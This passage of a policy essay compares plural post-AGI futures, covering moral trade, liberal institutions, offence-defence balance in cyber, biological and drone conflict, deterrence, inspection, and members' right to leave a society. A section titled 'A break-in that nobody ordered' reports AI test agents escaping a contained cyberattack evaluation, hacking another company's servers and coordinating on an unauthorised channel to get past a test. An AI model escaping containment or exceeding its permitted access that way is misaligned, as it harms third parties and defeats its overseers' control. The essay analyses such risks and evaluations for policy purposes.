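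Suppose nearby resources are 1 per cent of the total, and nine of the ten societies want only those. The tenth society, which has the right values, could then have the remaining 99 per cent, and the world would achieve nearly all possible value even if value was proportional to resources. But if three of the ten wanted as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, they would get 33 per cent each. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expects this sort of division, because people with many competing long-term values would want the outer region. Some environmentalists would want nobody to touch the distant galaxies.

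Forethought's essay accepts that two groups have little to gain from trading with each other if they value every extra galaxy equally and don't mind when they get it. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib reply that even such groups can increase the total resources available to them. One could specialise in spacecraft engines and the other in turning matter into computers, and both would gain from the time saved, because more of the universe moves out of reach every year. This is a good reply while there is still something to invent or reach, but the groups would still have to divide what they gained.

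Trade also makes extortion possible. If B cares deeply about animals and D doesn't, D could threaten to torture millions of them unless B handed over resources. The torture would take place inside D's own borders, so the framework's ban on attack might not cover it. Forethought's essay argues that, on views that give great weight to suffering, even a few threats carried out could destroy much of the future's value. A framework that relied on moral trade would need a rule against such threats, and therefore a guarantor able to judge what societies did within their own borders.

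### Markets and democracy instead

Goldstein and Salib doubt that humanity needs a special intermediate state. They defend "long-term liberalism", in which markets and democratic governments continue into the far future, with whatever reforms advanced AI makes necessary. They compare people who predict disaster to Karl Marx, who recognised real dangers in industrialisation, such as downward pressure on wages, but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond. Those societies created welfare states, and people found jobs that nobody in his time had imagined.

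The paper examines whether each standard argument for markets and democracy would still hold after the arrival of advanced AI and the settlement of space. A superintelligent planner could process far more information than Soviet planners did, but much of the information it would need is in people's heads and comes out only when they choose among goods at real prices. Even a perfect planner could not improve on a well-functioning market for one person without making someone else worse off. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an efficient market can still leave some people poor, and they rely on governments to redistribute wealth.

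Democracy gives leaders a reason to serve the public. A ruler with 100 million dollars to spend could give ten generals 10 million each, but could give half a million voters only 200 dollars each, so a ruler who needed their votes would do better to build hospitals. Elections also allow people to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which would be even more valuable if rulers could live for centuries. According to the paper, however, one argument for democracy would become weaker. Majorities may now judge better than individuals, but they would add less if technology made individual predictions very accurate.

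Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", because both sound liberal but might require illiberal policies. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the best possible, an expected value of 10 per cent. A liberal society would be certain to achieve 45 per cent. Only the coup could reach MacAskill's threshold, and Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option he would recommend.

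*No Easy Eutopia* largely answers this worry. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their 50 per cent threshold has no special significance, and that going from 10 to 20 per cent is as valuable as going from 45 to 55. On that reasoning, the liberal society is clearly better. Goldstein and Salib also credit MacAskill with many liberal proposals, including safeguards against AI-enabled coups. But the example shows that viatopia's formal definition is a poor guide to action.

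Their objection to the long reflection is stronger. An economy that grew by 3 per cent a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. A society that wanted 200 years to prepare for such a change would have to prevent it in the meantime, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. Among societies A to D, this would mean stopping A from doing things that harmed nobody directly. If the long reflection only means that people should keep debating how to live, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

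MacAskill's shorter, AI-assisted reflection would avoid most of this problem, but Goldstein and Salib foresee another. If a superintelligent AI system thought for the equivalent of millions of years and reached conclusions that people found bizarre, a government could force people to obey, which would be illiberal, or the system could try to persuade them and might fail.

They also imagine many societies, within a huge civilisation where some planets mostly govern themselves and the common rules become weaker as they cover more people. But they want to make markets and democracy permanent, not the right to leave, so Yarvin's company-owned countries would not qualify.

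Their confidence depends on liberal institutions still working when advanced AI arrives. They argue that values can become permanently locked in only if one institution dominates the world, which has never happened, and that elections and individual rights help prevent it. But D has neither, and elections in A would do little to protect C from A. Standard Oil, one of their examples of a giant that lost its dominance, faced a government strong enough to break it up, but no government has power over A. If the four societies elected a common legislature, its majority could ban whatever a minority valued most, which Forethought's essay lists as one way to lose the best futures.

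Even these liberals want some rules that ordinary votes can't change. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest limiting AI votes or how fast AI systems reproduce, and think many such rules would have to be constitutional. MacAskill likewise wants a viatopia to be hard to overturn, and a permanent pluralist wants the same for the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that a framework could resemble a constitution, which people can change if enough of them agree. But A, B and D might all agree to abolish the right to leave or C's right to refuse AI, and a rule strict enough to stop them would also stop people from correcting a mistake in the framework.

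## Can attacks between societies be prevented?

A right to leave that nobody can vote away would be of little use to C's members if D could destroy C. Disagreements about the best arrangement often start with disagreements about how easy such destruction will be. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people who most fear extreme misuse of AI will accept more concentrated power. Those who most fear lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to change, would rather spread power out and accept some disorder.

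### Why numbers matter

Suppose a world has 100 societies, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching a catastrophic attack in any given year. Each one looks safe on its own, since it would attack on average once in a thousand years. But the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999^100), and over 50 years it rises above 99 per cent. With only four such societies, the chance over 50 years would be about 18 per cent.

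If each society's yearly chance were 0.001 per cent, the 100 societies would together face a risk of about 5 per cent over 50 years. A guarantor might reduce the higher rate to this one by making attacks a hundred times rarer, while supporters of d/acc hope to do so by stopping 99 of every 100 attacks.

The calculation assumes that whether one society attacks has no bearing on whether another does. Real societies would influence each other. Suppose all 100 ran their armed forces on the same AI system, which had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, and attacked only when it failed. The yearly chance of at least one attack would then be 0.1 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent, but 100 attacks would come at once. As long as each society's own chance of attacking stays at 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one attack must lie between 0.1 and 10 per cent, however the attacks are related.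 Fear could raise those individual chances, though. If an attack by D convinces A to strike B before B can strike A, the 0.1 per cent figure no longer holds for any society.

Nobody knows the true rate either. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should put the 50-year risk at about 52 per cent, halfway between near-certainty and 5 per cent.

The number of societies matters less if the danger comes from individuals. A hundred societies contain no more would-be mass murderers than a single state with the same total population. Dividing the world adds to that danger only if some societies police their members badly or shelter would-be murderers.

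### The offence-defence balance

One traditional measure of the offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence, for example $3 million to overcome $1 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *Journal of Strategic Studies*) shows that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, so it is not necessarily a fixed property of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests, and ask what happens when both investments grow together.

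In one model, a computer system has a fixed number of undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders search at random, defenders repair whatever they find, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side can find 10, the attacker will on average have 9 usable flaws, because the defender will have repaired one of the 10 it found. If each side can find 50, the attacker has 25. If each can find 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each can find all 100, it has none. When both sides increase their investment equally, the attacker therefore benefits at first, but the defender benefits once investment is high enough.

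Their model of a ground invasion works in much the same way. A border has ten possible crossing points, each with room for a limited number of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. If each army is large enough to fill two points, the attacker can concentrate its troops while the defender has to spread out, and 60 per cent of the attacking force breaks through. If both armies are two and a half times that size, nobody breaks through, because the defender has enough troops at every point to stop them.

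In both models, a defender who has covered every point is safe against an attacker of any size, because extra attackers have no gap to use. This is encouraging for small societies, since C would only need to invest enough to close every gap in its own border and computers, even if A had a larger army and more programmers. An AI-free society with few computers also has fewer flaws to find.

The models are simple, and A could change the conditions they assume. It might invent weapons that break through with less than double strength, and new software brings new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the favourable result depends on defenders actually investing. Leading technology companies probably will, but a society that refuses AI tools or lags behind could stay in the range where more investment on both sides helps the attacker.

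*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives defenders another reason for caution. In its model, offensive AI both strengthens an attack and weakens the defender's AI. The weakening effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender invests. So even if a defender's spending initially achieves more than the attacker's, that advantage can shrink. The model compares what one more unit of spending achieves on each side, so the defender might still end up much safer than it began.

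*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours. "Offense-defense balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the damage done or the effort required, and people should try to shift the balance further towards defence whatever the answer is. This is sensible advice for a security agency, but anyone choosing between Buterin's arrangement and Bostrom's needs to know whether defence can win, and the answer may differ between kinds of attack.

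### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

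AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before.

These results do not mean that D could switch off B's hospitals. The networks were small and undefended, and each attack began with the attacker already inside. Only six of the timed tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI limited how much computing each model could use on those tasks, so the results understate what the models can do. AISI adds that defenders have used recent models to find many more flaws in their own systems, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires before the balance shifts toward defenders.

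How long A could keep such abilities to itself depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best systems to prepare before others get similar abilities without safeguards. The developer of an open model cannot withdraw it later or ban a dangerous user.

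The gap could also widen. AISI doesn't assume that open models will repeat the sudden jumps of spring 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a new open model beat GLM-5.2 in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, but was still far behind the leading American systems. The new model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

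Money would not be much of an obstacle for a small group. AISI estimates that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress. A few months might be enough for B's engineers, who can use the newest systems, to repair its software. C would have to rely on engineers elsewhere, or on having little that an attacker could reach by computer.

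### Biological attacks

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI systems now outperform experts with doctorates on written tests of biology, including open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory problems. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

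Laboratory work has been harder to improve with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

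Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent) and usually got further through each procedure before they stopped. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

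So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The laboratory was already equipped, participants didn't have to obtain materials, and they could not study at home. The AI systems tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

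If D wanted such a weapon, it would hire experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more for existential risk than help for novices, and will come sooner. A trained biologist can ask better questions and notice a wrong answer. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about untrained individuals, at least with 2025 systems, but very little about a small group of scientists inside A.

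Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, and their models don't easily apply to them. An infected traveller who slips through a gap in the border can do more harm than a single soldier, because the infection can spread and start an epidemic. But defenders don't have to close every gap, because imperfect protection can be enough to end an epidemic, as in Buterin's story. Filters and vaccines may still fail against a disease designed to get around them.

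Having the better AI system might not be enough for defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. A could lead the world in medicine and still have no defence against a weapon from D. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The evidence is thin, but the case for relying on defence looks weakest in biosecurity.

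### Drones and missiles

More missiles on both sides tend to help the attacker. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so an attack of 10 missiles lands 2.5 on average and an attack of 100 lands 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put up a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

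Defensive drones might be able to prevent attacks between societies. If they can hover in one place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, then larger swarms would favour the attacker at first, and the defender once there were enough drones to fill the air around the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". They were writing in 2019 about armed swarms that did not yet exist, so their analysis offers a way to think about drones but no evidence about how a battle would go.

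If A's automated factories can build a hundred drones for every one that C builds, C can be safe only if a fairly small number of drones is enough to protect its towns.

### Persuasion

Some persuasion is clearly hostile. If D sent C's farmers forged orders from their own council to open the border, nearly everyone would call it an attack. C could protect itself with little effort if the council signed its messages and the farmers made a habit of checking with it in person.

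Open persuasion is a harder case because the framework allows societies to compete for members this way. Experiments can measure how many people a message persuades, but not whether persuading them was an attack. C could protect itself completely by blocking everything from outside, but it would then keep its members ignorant in the way Nozick feared. No level of investment removes this conflict. At least a community has time to notice that it is losing an argument and reply, which it would not have in an epidemic.

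### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they got out and coordinated without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

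An outside investigation by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). It also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, as they tried to work out how to get past a hacking test.

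OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI also stresses that it ran the test with weaker safeguards than its normal products have. The case is therefore less typical of AI systems in everyday use, but a society preparing for war might well run similar tests.

There had been warning signs. An independent researcher later found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the company's network as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Researchers found no evidence that the May probing led to a break-in. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

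If OpenAI had been in A and Hugging Face in C, C's council would have found agents from A inside its systems before A's government knew about them, and would have had to decide whether A had attacked. The two real companies share a legal system and could call each other, but separate societies would need some arrangement for the days between an intrusion and an explanation. Accidents like this also add to each society's yearly chance of doing harm, even if its leaders are entirely peaceful.

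### Deterrence

Where defences are too weak to put an attacker off, the threat of punishment may still deter it. Suppose D would gain 100 from a secret cyberattack on B, but would lose 300 if B's friends identified and punished it. D has a reason to refrain if it thinks the chance of being identified is more than one in three. Deterrence therefore works best against an invasion, because the invader is easy to identify, and much less well against an epidemic that might be natural. It fails if D's leaders think they can destroy everyone able to retaliate.

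Keeping the peace this way can also be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes a large army and any war is a large one. A very large offensive advantage is less bad, because wars are more likely but tend to be quick and small. This suggests that defensive technology might leave people worse off if it only reduces a very large offensive advantage to a moderate one. However, the finding that wars tend to be small when offence is very strong does not apply to pathogens, which could make an enormous attack easy.

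In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

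The proposal might restrain A, whose data centres are large and hard to hide. It would restrain D much less if D ran a downloaded model on a modest number of machines. Sabotage is also an attack, so the framework would have to permit it in some cases, and D could claim that any large computer in A was a bid for domination. C could not carry out the sabotage without AI or an ally that had it, and would have to rely on B's or D's judgement.

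None of this deters a small group inside A that doesn't care what happens to A. The threat of retaliation gives A's government a strong reason to find the group, but if the search fails, the punishment falls on a million people who did nothing. Deterrence works even less well against accidents, because nobody decides to cause them. If C's allies had promised to retaliate at once for any intrusion, an escaped test could start a war. Waiting for an explanation reduces that danger, but it also gives a real attacker more time and a chance to claim the attack was an accident.

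### Mutual inspection

Societies could instead allow each other to inspect them. The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of how this might work. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's account, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The probing in May was outside that period.

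Inspection is most useful against accidents, because the society being inspected also wants to find the problem. If B's inspectors had noticed in May that A's test agents were taking over accounts in C, A's government would probably have welcomed the warning. But the inspectors would need to be there before anything went wrong and be free to choose what to examine.

D would have strong reasons to hide a weapons programme. Suppose inspectors visit twice a year, and each visit has a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret weapons laboratory. If D needs five years to build the weapon, the inspectors have almost a 90 per cent chance of finding the laboratory in time. If AI cuts the work to six months, they have only one visit and a 20 per cent chance. D could also refuse to admit inspectors. Its neighbours could take that as a warning and stop trading with D or strengthen their defences, but they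 would not know what D was building.

Inspectors would probably miss a small group in A, because they can visit data centres and government laboratories but not every flat with a computer. Finding the group would require the close domestic policing that Bostrom describes, which many people in A never agreed to. His more limited measure, close monitoring of the few companies that make DNA, would help only if the group had to buy from them.

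Inspection is harder for C, because its people have renounced advanced AI and may not understand what they see in A's laboratories. They could hire inspectors from B, but B might have its own reasons to tell C that all is well.

### Defensive alliances

A pact among A, B and C would make an invasion by D much less attractive. If D can field a force of 100 while B and C can field 60 each, D could defeat either one alone, but not both together. The allies could also share vaccines, software fixes and warnings. This help would be useful whoever launched an attack, so an alliance protects better than deterrence against a small group in A or an escaped AI system. But an alliance cannot stop the first release of a pathogen, and its members cannot share a vaccine until someone has made one.

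Alliances have familiar weaknesses. C may spend too little on its own defence because it expects B to protect it. B may decide, when D attacks, that C is not worth a war. A, which needs the others least, could demand a lot in return for staying. A pact that promises an automatic military response makes an accident more dangerous, but if each member is free to decide, D may attack in the hope that nobody will respond.

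The argument so far assumes that D stands alone. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says that it is fairly easy to analyse a group of cooperating societies facing one defector, but that writers have paid too little attention to rival alliances with incompatible values or claims to the same territory. If two societies regard the same hill as holy, the standard answer is a lottery, but nobody has worked out who would run it or make the loser accept the result. With 100 societies, two or three large blocs seem at least as likely as one bloc against a single aggressor. A war between blocs would involve many societies that had no quarrel of their own.

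A single alliance that included nearly everyone could avoid that war. But its army would be stronger than any member's, and it would have a say in what counted as an attack, so it would need most of the same controls as a central guarantor.

### What would settle the question

A decade without attacks would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. If 100 societies each had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of ten years without an attack. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that each society's yearly risk was no higher than 0.001 per cent would take roughly 3,000 years of peace. Getting an answer sooner would require testing the defences and the methods for identifying attackers.

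The most useful experiment in computing would pit AI attackers against active AI defenders, increase the resources of both, and measure whether successful attacks first became more common and then rarer. AISI has not done this yet, but it plans to add active defences to its tests. Someone should also run the experiment with a defender like C, who refuses AI help or gets it second-hand. If attacks on such a defender never became rarer, C would need either a protector or very few computers.

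In biology, researchers could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current AI systems and more participants, and run a separate study with trained biologists, using harmless organisms. They would also need to measure how much filters and rapid vaccines reduce the spread of ordinary respiratory diseases in whole towns. A failure in biology could kill more people than a failure in any of the other fields except nuclear weapons, so good results for software or drones could not make up for it.

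Governments could run joint exercises to test how well they can trace attacks. One team would stage an incident in a simulated network, and another would have a week to work out which society it came from and whether anyone had ordered it. If investigators were usually right, deterrence and alliances could be the main protection against D, and societies would have less reason to retaliate for accidents. Frequent mistakes would make it hard for even peaceful neighbours to trust each other.

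A mixed result is quite possible. Defending against cyberattacks and invasion might become easy enough for B and C to manage without a common army, while a few scientists could still make a disease that nobody could contain. B and C would then want somebody to control laboratories and the materials they use, including those in D.

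## Is membership voluntary?

Protecting a society from its neighbors' armies and diseases does nothing for a member whose own government treats her badly. Supporters of the ideal expect her to be safe because she can leave. She has a formal right to leave if no law or guard stops her, but she has a real one only if she also knows what other societies are like, can get into at least one of them, and can bear what she would lose by leaving.

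Some of that cost is easy to price, such as land she would have to abandon or wages she would lose while she retrained. Other losses are much harder to price, such as custody of her children or what she believes is her only hope of salvation. People in the same society can face very different totals, as in this invented example:

| Loss from leaving C | Single nurse, 25 | Farmer, 45 | Mother of four, 35 |
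|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Work and training | 3 | 25 | 60 |
| Family and friends | 8 | 15 | 170 |
| Language and local knowledge | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Standing and faith | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Total exit cost | 20 | 100 | 300 |

The mother has no property to lose because everything is in her husband's name, so she also has nothing to start again with.

### What exit costs allow rulers to take

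Suppose leaving costs the farmer K once and makes him better off by x every year afterwards. A gain next year matters less to him than the same gain now, so he discounts future gains at a yearly rate r. A gain of x a year that continues indefinitely is then worth x/r to him today. He will leave only if x/r is greater than K, so his rulers can keep him up to rK a year worse off than he would be under his best alternative without losing him. If K is 100 and r is 10 per cent, they can keep him worse off by 10 a year for as long as he stays.

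For the nurse the limit is 2 a year, and for the mother it is 30. The right to leave therefore gives the least protection to the people who would lose most by leaving. Age weakens the protection further. With only ten years left to enjoy a move, the farmer would put up with about 16 a year, and with five years left, about 26. Poverty can have a similar effect, because someone worried about next month's food may discount the future at 20 per cent, which doubles the farmer's basic figure to 20. Each limit is measured down from the person's best alternative, so if no other society will admit the mother, her right to leave sets no limit on what she must put up with.

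Equality before the law can protect people whom the right to leave does not, because rulers who have to treat everyone alike can take less. Suppose a village has 20 such nurses, 60 farmers and 20 mothers, and its rulers keep whatever the members give up. If the rulers impose a burden of 2 a year on everybody, nobody leaves and they collect 200. A burden of 10 drives out the nurses but brings in 800 from the other 80 people, while a burden of 30 leaves only the mothers and brings in 600. The rulers would therefore choose 10, a third of what the mothers would tolerate before leaving. If the rulers could set a separate burden for each person, they would take the full 30 from each mother and collect 1,240 in total without losing anybody.

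Help with the cost of leaving also protects people who never claim it. A guaranteed grant of 50 would halve the farmer's exit cost and reduce his limit from 10 to 5. If one member in a hundred left each year, the grants would cost 0.5 per member per year.

Anyone the society expels suffers the same losses as someone who leaves. A farmer who speaks against a council that can expel him risks losing 100, so heavy losses from leaving can weaken what Hirschman called voice as well as exit. Carson argues that no society can do without voice, because every society contains workplaces, power grids and shared housing that need a single policy.

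Making it easier to leave a society can also leave some people worse off. If C's only surgeon could move to B without losing anything, she could demand almost anything from patients who couldn't follow her. People are safest from each other's power when each can leave about as easily as the other.

### Kukathas and his critics

Kukathas thinks that the freedom to leave is enough. In his view, having a lot to lose by leaving does not by itself make anyone unfree. If B doubled its pensions, its members would lose more by leaving, but it would be odd to accuse B of imprisoning them. Norton traces Kukathas's position to a disagreement with the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka derives toleration from people's freedom to question their own communities, so he would not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas puts toleration first, so he would leave such a group alone out of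 respect for conscience and to keep the peace.

The pension example is fair, but B's motive for raising pensions doesn't matter here. Once members depend on the money, B's rulers can treat them worse in other ways without losing them.

Green points out in *Rights of Exit* (1998) that churches, universities and families impose restrictions that would be obviously unjust if a state imposed them, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". He accepts that people can freely take large risks, but asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no other rights. This test is harder for the ideal to pass than for an ordinary church. A woman who leaves a church in Toronto keeps her citizenship, her doctor and the protection of the courts, while a woman who leaves C may lose her church, her state and her employer on the same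 day. If citizens of a state need more than the right to emigrate, members of C also need more than the right to leave.

Green also notices that Kukathas would forbid groups to treat people in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways, and sees no basis for this ban in the rest of Kukathas's argument. If leaving is a sufficient remedy for other kinds of mistreatment, Kukathas needs to explain why it is not sufficient for cruelty.

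The political theorist Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that a group should be free to run itself as it likes if its members are adults of sound mind who take part voluntarily. He also asked which losses a liberal state should prevent or compensate when someone leaves a group. An excommunicated believer loses the sacraments, which no government can restore to her. Her old friends may stop visiting, which is their legal right. But if her employer dismisses her for changing her religion, the state can forbid the dismissal or compensate her. Barry's distinction is useful where a state outside the group can step in. In C, the employer, the council and the congregation might be the same people, so there might be no separate authority to protect her.

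Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but argue that a right not to be stopped from leaving is insufficient unless people are also actually able to leave. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, had made a similar argument about women and girls in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early, and learn from childhood that their role is to serve others. This makes leaving harder, so the people with the strongest reasons to go are often the least able to. Leaving is also a poor remedy for a woman who loves her religion and wants fair treatment within it.

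The best reply is that outsiders would have to inspect C's schools and families and overrule its parents to give every woman in C the education and money to leave. If A supplied most of the inspectors, C might soon resemble A. Some women in C have also thought hard about the alternatives and would resent a theory that classed them as captives. But these points count against heavy intervention, and a resettlement grant would not require anyone to inspect a family. According to the abstract of Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), the scope of an exit right depends on the group a person leaves, the society she hopes to enter, and her own role and status. That does not settle whether anybody owes her help. Fagan's *The challenge of cultural diversity* (2018) takes a middle position, treating the right as a possible way to ease tensions between British politics, liberal theory and human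 rights law, but one of limited value.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka imagines a world where leaving is easy, an enormous archipelago of habitable islands with fast, cheap travel between them. According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, Otsuka suggests that respect for people's choices would then require everyone to accept even oppressive or hierarchical islands as legitimate. He means this as a thought experiment, not a defence of any actual regime. In the model, K would be close to zero, so people would put up with bad treatment only if they preferred the island in spite of it. A critic would then have to object to their preference or to how they came to have it.

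### Leaving a Hutterite colony

The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned what people can take with them when they leave a group. A Manitoba colony of Hutterites, a Christian group who hold their property in common, expelled members who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. Two of them sued for a share of the colony's assets. Green explains that the Supreme Court of Canada refused, upholding the group's religious autonomy.

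Suppose a colony worth $6 million has 60 adult members. An equal share would be $100,000, and someone who left after thirty years of work would get none of it. In the colony's favour, members know that the property belongs to the church. If everyone could withdraw a share, ten departures would force the colony to find $1 million, perhaps by selling land that the others farm. Locke proposed a comparable rule for states, under which a landowner who had never expressly accepted a government could leave it, provided he gave up the land.

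A fixed payment to each person who leaves, based on what people need to start again, would be a reasonable compromise. At $20,000 each, ten departures would cost the colony $200,000. Some states already limit similar penalties within families. Swedish law reserves at least half of an estate for the children regardless of the will, so parents cannot entirely disinherit a daughter who abandons their religion.

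Common ownership is especially important for C, because on Nozick's principles one way C could ban AI was to hold all its land in common. Under that arrangement, people who left C would leave with nothing.

In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a colony over an expulsion because it had not given proper notice. The colony's lawyers had written to one member and two others to say that the colony had expelled them and that they must leave before a higher church court was due to meet. Fair procedure makes it harder for a council to silence critics by threatening to expel them, but it does not help anyone who wants to leave.

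### Children

Adults can compare C with other societies before they join. Their children start out in C, and the children's schooling affects whether they could ever live anywhere else. Alexander's UniGov would therefore send every child a teacher, but Kukathas would not.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are a Christian group who live mainly by farming and keep apart from modern society. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish families stopped sending theirs, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade. A county court fined the fathers $5 each. The parents believed high school would endanger their children's salvation, and John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory attendance would eventually destroy the Amish community.

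The Court sided with the parents. It relied on the group's three centuries of history and on the practical training that Amish teenagers get at home. It concluded that missing one or two years of school would not stop them from supporting themselves or being good citizens. Justice Byron White agreed, but said he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. He thought some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for a life they might choose later.

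Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Frieda Yoder, 15, had testified that she herself opposed high school on religious grounds, so Douglas accepted the result in her father's case. Nobody had asked the other two children, so he wanted new hearings for them. He thought the courts could ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a survey had counted only 256. He warned that a child whose parents ended his schooling early would be "forever barred" from the diversity of the modern world.

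It would be better to hear from the children, but Frieda had grown up among the Amish and was testifying in a case against her own father. A girl in C who says she doesn't want to learn about AI may be right about herself, but she has had little chance to find out whether she is.

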